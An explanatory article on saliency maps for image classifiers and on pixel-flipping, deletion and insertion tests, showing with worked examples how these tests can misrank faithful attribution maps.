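# Pixel-flipping evaluation of saliency maps and why it can reward poor explanations

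## Saliency maps and the difficulty of checking them

A saliency map scores each pixel in an image by its importance to a computer program's classification of that image. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. Pixel flipping tests a map by masking pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measuring how fast the classifier's output falls. Researchers use the results to rank methods of making saliency maps. They need an indirect test because nobody has the correct scores to compare a map with.

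### What a classifier puts out

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each applying small learned filters to the output of the layer below. They are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The trained network takes in a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and outputs 1,000 class scores, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. The scores have no fixed scale and can be negative. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

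The last step in most networks is the softmax, a formula that turns the scores into positive numbers adding up to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

People read $P_c$ as the probability of class $c$. The softmax never changes which class comes first, but it makes each class's value depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1. The leading class has a softmax value of 0.87. If the score of 3 drops to 1, the leader's softmax value rises to 0.96, although its own score is still 5. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that maximise a class's score before softmax, because a search can raise the softmax value just by lowering the other classes' scores. Papers use "class score" for either quantity, although a pixel can affect one without affecting the other.

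Accuracy is the share of test images for which the predicted class matches the label a person assigned. The network of Simonyan and colleagues ranked the wrong class first on 39.7% of its validation images, so its accuracy was 60.3%. A class score, by contrast, is computed for a single image, and it can fall far without changing accuracy, as long as the correct class still scores highest.

### Where the maps come from

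A saliency map is computed for one image, one classifier and usually one class. It gives each pixel a score, and these scores rank all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Researchers have proposed many procedures for computing the scores, called attribution methods, and eight of them recur in the debate over pixel flipping.

The simplest saliency map is the **input gradient**. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a weight measures how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Their map takes the absolute value of each derivative and keeps the largest value across the three colour channels. A high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would change the score a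 lot, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall because the absolute value removes the sign.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Because of the multiplication, a pixel whose value is zero can never look important. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if zero stands for black, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background won't show the ball.

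**DeConvNet** and **guided backpropagation** change how the gradient passes back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the image. DeConvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), instead lets the backward signal through only if the signal itself is positive, but is otherwise essentially the gradient. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, imposes both conditions. This blocks many routes back to the image, and *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the resulting map has many more zero-valued pixels than the plain gradient. Pixels tied at zero can't be ranked against each other, which is a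 problem for any test that needs a ranking.

**Integrated Gradients** addresses a weakness of derivatives. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ its output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x=2$ the function is flat and the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy is to average the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image:

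$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values then add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the network's output on the image and on the reference.

SmoothGrad adds different random noise to each of several copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced the method, judged the results by eye and found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

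**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the class score and hands it back down the network as "relevance". In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ splits it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, the activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$:

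$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score. Positive values represent evidence for the class, and negative values represent evidence against it. One of several LRP variants, epsilon-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this variant is equivalent to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, so a comparison that includes both for such a network tests the same method twice.

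**Grad-CAM** works near the top of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a set of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score before softmax with respect to each grid $A^k$, average it over the grid to get a single weight $\alpha_k^c$, and form

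$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only regions that support the class. In the widely used VGG network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

### Dots and patches

Two maps can agree on the rough location of the evidence and still produce very different masks, because their textures differ. The input gradient is speckled. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives at a single pixel. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly. As a result, neighbouring pixels easily end up far apart in the ranking, and the few hundred highest-ranked pixels are scattered across the image as single dots. Multiplying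 the gradient by the input or averaging gradients along a path does not fix this. Ancona and colleagues observed that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and epsilon-LRP all vary more from one pixel to the next than maps made by covering the image with patches.

DeConvNet and guided backpropagation also work at the level of single pixels. Their maps look cleaner and pick out fine detail such as a cat's stripes, so the high values tend to form thin structures. Other variants of LRP can be less noisy than the gradient or DeConvNet, but they also assign relevance pixel by pixel. SmoothGrad lies in between because averaging removes much of the speckle, though *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that some noise remains because some random samples fall outside the range of valid pixel values.

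Grad-CAM differs from the other methods in that its interpolated grid gives adjacent pixels nearly the same value, so the highest-ranked pixels form one or a few smooth patches. Masking by a Grad-CAM map therefore removes whole patches of the image, while masking by a gradient map removes scattered pixels.

### A faithful map can look wrong

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) distinguishes two standards for judging a saliency map. A map is faithful if it reflects how the classifier reached its output, and plausible if it agrees with what a person would expect to matter.

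Suppose a classifier has learned the class "cow" from photographs in which nearly every cow stands in a meadow, and now responds to the grass. A faithful saliency map of its decision would highlight the grass and not the cow. This map would help anyone looking for the classifier's fault because it shows the fault accurately, even though most people would call it a bad map. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar response in a real network, where a set of photographs that activated one feature map in the fifth layer seemed unrelated but all had grass in the background.

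Wang and Wang used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose workings are fully known. They changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to the score of every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the faithful map, which multiplies each weight by its pixel value, now peaked in an empty corner. They then applied a common plausibility check, which a map passes if its highest point falls inside a box around the digit. The pass rate fell from 100% to 0%.

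Whether a saliency map is faithful depends on which output it is meant to explain. In this example, the corner pixel adds the same amount to all ten scores, so it cancels in the softmax and does not affect which digit the classifier chooses. The map with the bright corner is faithful to the class score before softmax, but it would mislead as an explanation of why the classifier chose a 7 over a 1.

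In a second experiment, Wang and Wang took an untrained deep network, VGG-16 with random weights, and altered the test photographs imperceptibly until it classified 99.956% of them correctly. The network had learned nothing about objects, so there is no reason to expect a faithful saliency map to highlight them. Its Grad-CAM maps do look poor, but Wang and Wang argue that this may not be Grad-CAM's fault.

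A map can also look plausible without explaining the classifier's decision. An edge detector draws neat outlines around objects without using the classifier. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a subtler example, a map for the digit 3 that highlights the whole digit. The map looks sensible but doesn't explain why the image is a 3 rather than an 8. Part of the explanation is the blank gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke.

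### No answer key

Accuracy is easy to measure because each test image comes with a label, but no one can label how important each of 50,176 pixels is to a network, since that depends on the network and not on the picture. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth and judged their maps by eye, checking whether the highlights sat on the object and whether, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" favoured the monkey. These checks assess only whether a map is plausible, as does measuring how much of it falls inside a hand-drawn box. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the box measure could mislead. Their map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marks the leaf, which may well have helped the network reach its answer. When a map looks strange, the cause could be the classifier or the attribution method, and inspecting the map more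 closely does not show which. For example, the speckle in gradient maps may be an artefact of rapidly fluctuating derivatives, or the network may really depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for both.

Even complete knowledge of the classifier would not always settle which saliency map is correct. Ancona and colleagues use a formula for the future value of two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Each unit of money adds far more to the future value in the second investment than in the first. But with 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second, the first contributes 10,500 and the second 1,000. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The input gradient gives the value added per unit invested, and gradient times input gives the total contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues offer a harder case, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and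 a reference point of zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from the theory of cost sharing, credits half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

One way to evaluate saliency methods is to set axioms they must satisfy, for instance that two networks computing the same function must receive the same map. Axioms can rule out a method, but they cannot show whether its map of a particular photograph is right, so researchers turned to experiments.

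Zeiler and Fergus had already tested whether their network recognised objects or merely their surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". This test doesn't require anyone to decide where the network ought to look. Samek and colleagues, extending an earlier test by Bach and colleagues, used the same idea to evaluate saliency maps. They altered the image in the order set by a map and measured the change in the classifier's output.

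## How the pixel-flipping test works

The test needs a trained classifier, a set of images and an attribution method. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record its output for one class, usually the class it predicts.
2. Compute the saliency map for that class.
3. Sort the pixels by their map values, highest first.
4. Mask the pixels at the top of the list by putting a replacement value, such as black, where each one was.
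5. Run the classifier on the masked image and record its output for the same class.
6. Mask the next pixels on the list, leave the earlier ones masked, and repeat until no pixels remain or the masking reaches a preset limit.

The recorded outputs form a curve that starts at the output for the intact image and usually falls. Averaging over many images gives one curve for each attribution method, and most papers reduce that curve to a single number. The map always comes from the intact image, so the pixel ranking stays fixed while the image changes. The test uses only this ranking, so doubling every value in the map would leave the result unchanged.

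### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues devised the test to check LRP on handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these images is either black, coded as 1, or white, coded as −1, so multiplying a pixel's value by −1 flips it to the other color.

They averaged the network's output over about 1,000 images of the digit 3 and about 1,000 of the digit 4. The output for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP values first, but only slowly when they started with the pixels whose values were closest to zero. They also computed the map for a wrong class, "8", on images of a 3 and flipped the pixels with the most negative values, which counted as evidence against an 8. Partway through, the network began to classify the 3 as an 8.

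Flipping pixels can add strokes to a digit as well as erase them. Flipping the white pixels in the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 draws in the missing stroke, and Bach and colleagues noticed that flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Some of the fall in the output for "3" may therefore have come from new evidence for another digit. The researchers called their analysis "semi-quantitative" and offered the test as "a starting point".

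### Colour photographs

A pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite, so Samek and colleagues replaced pixels with random values drawn from a uniform distribution. They masked square regions of 9 by 9 pixels instead of single pixels. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They called the order from highest to lowest map value "most relevant first".

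The experiment repeated the masking ten times for each image because the noise differs from one draw to the next. Each repetition stopped after 100 regions, which together covered 15.7% of the image. With 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, each attribution method required about five million classifier runs per collection. The saliency maps explained the class the network predicted, so the test required no human labels.

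The comparison covered the input gradient, DeConvNet and LRP, with random orderings as a control. LRP scored best on all three datasets, while the gradient scored below the random orderings on one.

The score in this comparison was the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ masking steps, and $L$ is the total number of steps. The function $f$ is the classifier's score for the chosen class, so each term in the sum is the drop in score after $k$ steps. There are $L+1$ terms because the sum includes the intact image, for which the drop is zero. The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. On a graph, the AOPC corresponds to the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the starting score. A steep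 early drop makes this area large, so a larger AOPC counts as better.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has four pixels and its class score is the sum of their contributions, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Replacing a pixel with zero removes only that pixel's contribution.

| Order of masking | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Total fall at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 6.0 |
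| Least relevant first | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 4.0 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5.0 |

The model's output starts at 10 and ends at 0 for every order, because masking all four pixels always gives the same blank image. The order affects only the outputs in between, so the AOPC must fall between 4.0 and 6.0. A map that swaps the top two pixels gets 5.8. A map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the full 6.0, although it greatly overstates the first pixel's share.

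### Deletion, insertion and other variants

Many papers report the deletion and insertion scores, which *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are set to zero in the order given by the map. This is pixel flipping with the area taken under the curve instead of over it, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, the test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in the order given by the map, and measures the area under the rising curve, so a higher score is better.

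Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to compare Grad-CAM with their own method, RISE, on the ResNet-50 network. RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677. RISE builds its maps by dimming random parts of the image to zero thousands of times and observing the class probability. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, which may have given RISE an advantage, but RISE also did better on insertion, which started from a blurred image.

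The two scores can rank saliency maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. RISE did especially well on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper argues for deletion because it tests the classifier on images close to the original, whereas the paper's version of insertion starts from an all-black image. That advantage applies mainly to the early steps, since deletion carried to the end also produces a blank image.

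Another variant masks the pixels in both orders and subtracts the area under one curve from the area under the other. In the worked example, the average score along the curve is 6 when the least relevant pixels go first and 4 when the most relevant go first, a difference of 2. A random ordering gives a difference of zero on average, which makes the number easier to interpret than an AOPC of 5.0. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses this difference.

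An accuracy curve replaces the class score with the share of images that the classifier still gets right. *Learn to Rank* (2026) plots such curves for both masking orders alongside deletion and insertion. If a rival class in the worked example had a constant score of 5, the correct class would lose its lead at the second step when the most relevant pixels are masked first, and at the third step when the least relevant are masked first. The accuracy curve would not show any other changes in the score.

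Some variants rescale the area so that it can be compared across classifiers. Suppose a second classifier also gives the four-pixel image a score of 10, but each pixel contributes 2.5. Every ordering then has an AOPC of 5.0, so no map can reach the 6.0 that was possible with the first classifier. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the lowest and highest possible AOPC depend on the classifier, and argues that comparing raw AOPC between classifiers can therefore mislead. It proposes using these limits to rescale the score. Finding them takes a lot of computation because it means searching over orderings, and even ten regions can be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

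The starting score causes a similar problem within a single model. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied a deletion test to a pedestrian detector. The area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the detector's score before any masking. Weak detections had small areas, normally a sign of a faithful map, largely because their curves started low. Dividing by the starting score gave unstable results when that score was close to zero, so Florez-Zela compared only detections with similar starting scores.

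A truncated area covers just the first part of the curve, so the score depends only on the top of the ranking. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the area over the first 5% and the first 20% of pixels. If masking stops after two pixels in the worked example, a map that ranks the last two in the wrong order gets the same score as the correct one.

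### Choices the user has to make

Quantus is a software library for evaluating saliency maps. Its pixel-flipping function cites Bach and colleagues' experiment, but by default it sets pixels to black instead of flipping them. The table compares Quantus's defaults with the earlier protocols.

| Choice | Bach and colleagues | Samek and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion | Quantus, default |
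|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of masking | single pixels | 9 by 9 regions | a chosen number of pixels per step | one pixel per step |
| Replacement | value times −1 | uniform noise | zero | black |
| Output | score for the true digit | score for the predicted class | probability of the predicted class | softmax probability |
| Summary | curve | AOPC | area under the curve | curve, with the area as an option |

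The **step size** determines how many times the classifier must run. Masking a 224 by 224 image one pixel at a time takes 50,176 runs. Larger steps take fewer runs, but the scores then don't depend on the order of pixels within a step. With steps of two pixels, the scores in the worked example are 10, 3 and 0, whether the map ranks the 4 or the 3 first.

The user must also decide whether to rank pixels by their signed or absolute values. Quantus keeps the sign by default, while MambaLIFT ranks by absolute value. Suppose the example has a fifth pixel with a contribution of −5, so that the intact image scores 5. A signed ranking masks this pixel last and gives an AOPC of 5.8. An absolute ranking masks it first, which raises the score from 5 to 10, and the AOPC is only 0.8. A random ordering averages 2.5, so ranking by absolute value makes the map look worse than chance even though its values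 are exactly right.

Quantus has five settings for the replacement value: black, white, the mean, and two kinds of random value. This choice can change the results, so MambaLIFT ran its main comparison with the mean colour and repeated it with a blur.

The **recorded output** can be the class score before softmax or the softmax probability, which is the default in Quantus. Suppose the model in the four-pixel example has one other class, whose score is always 0. Masking the most important pixel first lowers the class score from 10 to 6, but the probability only drops from 0.99995 to 0.998. Masking the least important pixel last lowers the score only from 1 to 0, but the probability drops much more, from 0.73 to 0.50.

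### The test in 2026

Researchers still use pixel flipping to rank attribution methods, including those for newer kinds of classifier. MambaLIFT tested its maps on 1,000 images with VMamba, a classifier that uses a different type of layer than a convolutional network does. It reported a larger difference between the two masking orders than an earlier method achieved.

*Playing the Network Backward* tested methods on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses the transformer design common in language models. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, had the lowest area over the first 20% of pixels, at 6.43. The paper's new method scored 7.48 and the plain gradient 8.08. The new method placed more of its map inside the outlines of objects than any competitor, but the paper concludes from the flipping scores that the LRP methods remain more faithful. The paper also used those scores, together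 with a related measure, to choose one of the two settings it reports for each method, so the test influences how the maps look as well as how they rank.

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and write an answer, so they have no fixed list of classes. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the likelihood the model assigned to its original answer as the image changed. They scaled it so that the intact image scored 100 and a blank image 0. On photographs from the COCO collection, masking the 5% of pixels ranked highest by their own maps reduced the score to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for AttnLRP, the next best of the seven methods.

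The ranking of the methods was less stable in the insertion test. On another dataset, OpenPSG, AttnLRP ranked last after the first 5% of pixels had been restored and first after 30%. Gong and colleagues judged their maps about as faithful as the alternatives or better, and valued them because they took little compute. They then trained the model with a reward for maps that fell inside boxes drawn by people.

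*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It divides the image into at most 20 groups of patches, masks one group at a time and feeds the altered image back to the model. A second version also masks parts of the question. The written reasoning stays fixed throughout because the map is meant to explain it.

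### From a fast fall to a better map

All these rankings treat a faster fall as a sign of a more faithful map. The inference has two premises:

- Masking a pixel removes the information in it and does nothing else.
- The output falls in proportion to the importance of the information that masking removes.

If both are true, the map that produces the faster fall ranks the more important pixels higher, so it is the better map.

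Both premises hold exactly in the four-pixel example. Setting a pixel to zero deletes one term from a sum, so the score falls by the size of that term. Because all four contributions differ, only the correct ranking has the highest AOPC.

For deep networks, the usual justification argues only that a good map will produce a fast fall in the model's response. Samek and colleagues wrote that ranking the most sensitive regions first implies a steep fall, and *Tracing the Evidence* likewise expects a faithful map to make the response decrease rapidly. To rank methods, a researcher has to infer the reverse, that a fast fall means a good map, which holds only if nothing else can produce a fast fall. Petsiuk and colleagues made this inference explicitly when they wrote that a sharp drop means a good explanation. Yet when they explained why they replaced pixels with a constant value instead of a blur,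 they described the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". Masking can fool a classifier by adding something to the image as well as by removing information.

Gong and colleagues' insertion results suggest that visible pixels may affect a model's score through more than the information they carry. On OpenPSG, they started with a blank image, which scores zero, and restored the 5% of pixels that each of seven saliency methods ranked highest. If those pixels had only added evidence for the model's answer, the score would have risen above zero. It was negative for all seven methods, from −2.7 for Gong and colleagues' own maps to −11.8 for AttnLRP.

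## What a fast fall in the output does and does not measure

Even if masking a pixel removed its information and did nothing else, pixel flipping would still depend on its second premise, that the output falls in proportion to the importance of the missing information. Models with two or three inputs are enough to test this premise, because setting an input to zero removes it completely and its contribution is easy to calculate by hand.

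### When contributions add up

Take a class score that is a weighted sum, $S(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the replacement value be zero. Masking pixel $i$ lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, the pixel's contribution, whichever other pixels are already missing. If $c_p$ is the contribution of the pixel that goes at step $p$, it is missing from the score at that step and at every later one, which makes $L-p+1$ steps. Therefore

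$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{p=1}^{L}(L-p+1)\,c_p$$

The first contribution counts $L$ times and the last only once, so the sum is largest when the pixels are ordered from largest contribution to smallest. If a pixel comes right after one with a smaller contribution, swapping the two raises the sum by the difference between their contributions. Repeating such swaps sorts all the pixels, so no other order gives a larger sum. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses a similar sum to derive the best deletion order for a linear model, and adds that the methods that are best for deletion are also best for insertion.

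The proof works because no pixel's effect depends on the others. It would still hold if the score applied a different function to each pixel and then added the results. Wang and Wang call this independence a very strong assumption that holds only for linear additive models. Deep networks do not satisfy it. Even for a linear model, the proof applies only when the test records the class score and the map is meant to show contributions. If either condition fails, a correct map can score worse than another map.

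### Accuracy can penalise a correct map

Some versions of the test record accuracy instead of the class score. Wang and Wang built a linear classifier with two features and three classes to show what can go wrong. Both features have the value 1, and class 1 is correct.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of feature 1 | 2 | √6 ≈ 2.45 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | |
| Weights of feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
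| Scores, nothing masked | 3 | 2.45 | 2.24 | class 1 |
| Scores, feature 1 masked | 1 | 0 | 0 | class 1 |
| Scores, feature 2 masked | 2 | 2.45 | 2.24 | class 2 |

Feature 1 contributes 2 to the score of class 1 and feature 2 contributes 1, so a correct map for class 1 ranks feature 1 first. Masking feature 1 lowers the class score from 3 to 1 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Masking feature 2 lowers the score only to 2, but class 2 then scores higher and the prediction becomes wrong. At the first step, the accuracy curve therefore drops for the incorrect map and stays level for the correct one. Using the class score instead ranks the maps correctly, with an AOPC of 1.67 for the correct order and 1.33 for the reverse.

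The reversal happens because feature 1 supports all three classes, and supports class 2 more strongly than class 1. Removing feature 1 therefore increases class 1's lead over class 2 from 0.55 to 1. Feature 2 supports only class 1, so removing it shrinks that lead. Accuracy depends on which class scores highest, but a saliency map for class 1 shows only what each feature adds to class 1's score.

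The softmax probability has the same problem because it also depends on every class's score. In the same example, masking feature 1 raises the probability of class 1 from 0.49 to 0.58, and masking feature 2 lowers it to 0.26. A deletion score computed from probabilities would rank the two maps in the wrong order, as accuracy does.

Wang and Wang recommend recording the change in the class score. A researcher who wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another may reasonably record a probability or accuracy, but the map should then explain the difference between the classes. For class 1 against class 2, that map would give feature 1 a value of −0.45 and feature 2 a value of 1, and the accuracy curve would be consistent with it. The counterexample proves that a reversal can happen, but it does not show how often one happens with photographs.

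### Sensitivity and contribution

A map can also do poorly in pixel-flipping because it describes something other than what masking measures. For example, a linear score with weights 5 and 1 and inputs 0.1 and 3 has a total of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The input gradient assigns the two features 5 and 1, while gradient times input assigns them 0.5 and 3. These maps rank the features in opposite orders, but both are correct, because the first measures how sensitive the score is to each feature and the second measures how much each feature contributes to the total.

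Pixel flipping sets inputs to a replacement value, so it favours the product:

| Order of masking | Score after 0, 1 and 2 steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 3.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.17 |
| By weight | 3.5, 3.0, 0 | 1.33 |
| Random, averaged over both orders | 3.5, 1.75, 0 | 1.75 |

The gradient map scores worse than chance although it contains no error.

Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes what happens under infinitesimally small changes to the image. A global attribution describes a feature's effect on the output relative to a reference value. They show how the two are related when a single pixel $x_i$ goes to zero:

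$$S_c(x)-S_c(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x_i\to\alpha x_i} d\alpha$$

When the first masking step sets a pixel to zero, the output falls by the pixel's value times its average gradient as it fades from its actual value to zero. The input gradient leaves out the pixel's value and measures the slope only at the start of that fade. A nearly black pixel can therefore have a steep gradient even though turning it fully black barely changes the output.

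Wang and Wang conclude that pixel flipping should evaluate only maps of additive contribution, not maps of sensitivity or anything else. This is slightly too strict, because if someone presents a gradient map as a list of the pixels that supplied the evidence for a decision, pixel flipping tests that claim directly. A low score counts against the claim, but it is no evidence that the map misstates the classifier's sensitivity. To check sensitivity, a researcher would have to change each pixel by the same small amount and compare the changes in the classifier's output.

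### Pixels that act together

In a deep network, the effect of masking one pixel can depend on which others are still visible. A constructed example with three inputs shows how this can affect the ranking:

$$S(x)=\min(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3$$

The first term behaves like a detector that responds only when two parts of an object are both present. All three inputs equal 1, so the score is 1.4. The replacement value is zero. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not change the formula.

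| Order of masking | Score after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Sum of these scores | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Random, averaged over all orders | 0.6, 0.13, 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Masking $x_1$ removes the whole first term. After that, masking $x_2$ has no effect, so masking $x_3$ next lowers the output fastest. A map that ranks $x_1$ first and $x_2$ last therefore gets the best score, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. By symmetry, the order $x_2, x_3, x_1$ scores just as well, so two maps that disagree about which input is most important both get the best score.

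Shapley–Shubik, the cost-sharing method, would credit $x_1$ and $x_2$ with 0.5 each and $x_3$ with 0.4, which seems a reasonable description of the model. But the resulting ranking scores 0.85, slightly below the average for a random order, even though every removal in this example is clean.

Redundant inputs cause a different difficulty. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful. Deleting any one of these words leaves the verdict unchanged because the other two are enough. Replacing the minimum in the example with a maximum creates the same redundancy. Masking $x_1$ alone then has no effect, so the best single input to mask is $x_3$, which lowers the score to 1.0. But the best pair to mask is $x_1$ and $x_2$, which lowers it to 0.4. Since this pair does not include $x_3$, no ordering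 can be best at both steps.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), Møller, Ibragimov and Igel call the missing condition monotonicity, meaning that the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n+1$. They prove that under this condition, the ordering with the best area also gives the best set of every size. They concede that the condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but argue that anyone who shows a single map for an image already assumes it. That is a fair point, so part of the fault lies with the maps. A single ranking cannot express that two pixels matter only together or that either can replace the other.

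Such interactions seem to occur in image classifiers. Ancona and colleagues made maps by covering parts of a photograph with grey patches. The maps depended strongly on patch size, and only the larger patches produced maps that focused on the main subject. If effects simply added up, a large patch would have the same effect as the sum of the small patches inside it. The grey patches may have had side effects of their own, but Ancona and colleagues attributed the difference to the network's nonlinearity.

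### Maps with the same ranking tie

Pixel flipping uses only the order of the values in a map, not their size, so a map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1 got full marks in the four-pixel example. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), Walker, Simon and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of an oystercatcher. They added a constant, equal to 5% or 10% of the map's highest value, to every pixel of a guided backpropagation map. This made the previously blank background appear to matter a little everywhere, but the score stayed the same because the order of the pixels had not changed.

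One argument is that a pixel's value should be proportional to its effect on the output. If one pixel has the value 4 and another has the value 1, the first should have four times the effect. Doubling both values preserves this ratio, but adding 1 to both changes it to 5 to 2. A test of proportionality should therefore give the same score after the doubling and a lower score after the addition.

The Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) test compares two curves. The first is the usual curve of the class probability, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The second is the share of the map's total value in the pixels processed so far. At each step, MAS uses the gap between the curves as a penalty, subtracting it from the insertion curve and adding it to the deletion curve, where lower is better.

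In the four-pixel example, the rescaled score under deletion is 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0. For the map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the share of the total value still unmasked takes the same values, so the penalty is zero. For the map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1, the share drops to 0.06 after the first step, while the score is still at 0.6. The gaps at the next two steps are 0.27 and 0.09, so this map is penalized and the two maps no longer tie.

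Walker and colleagues give a case where the penalty reverses a ranking. On a photograph of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had an area under the insertion curve of 0.992, against 0.975 for guided backpropagation. The Integrated Gradients map was speckled with small values outside the aircraft and received a penalty of 0.183, while the cleaner guided backpropagation map received 0.067. Subtracting the penalties gave final scores of 0.809 for the Integrated Gradients variant and 0.908 for guided backpropagation.

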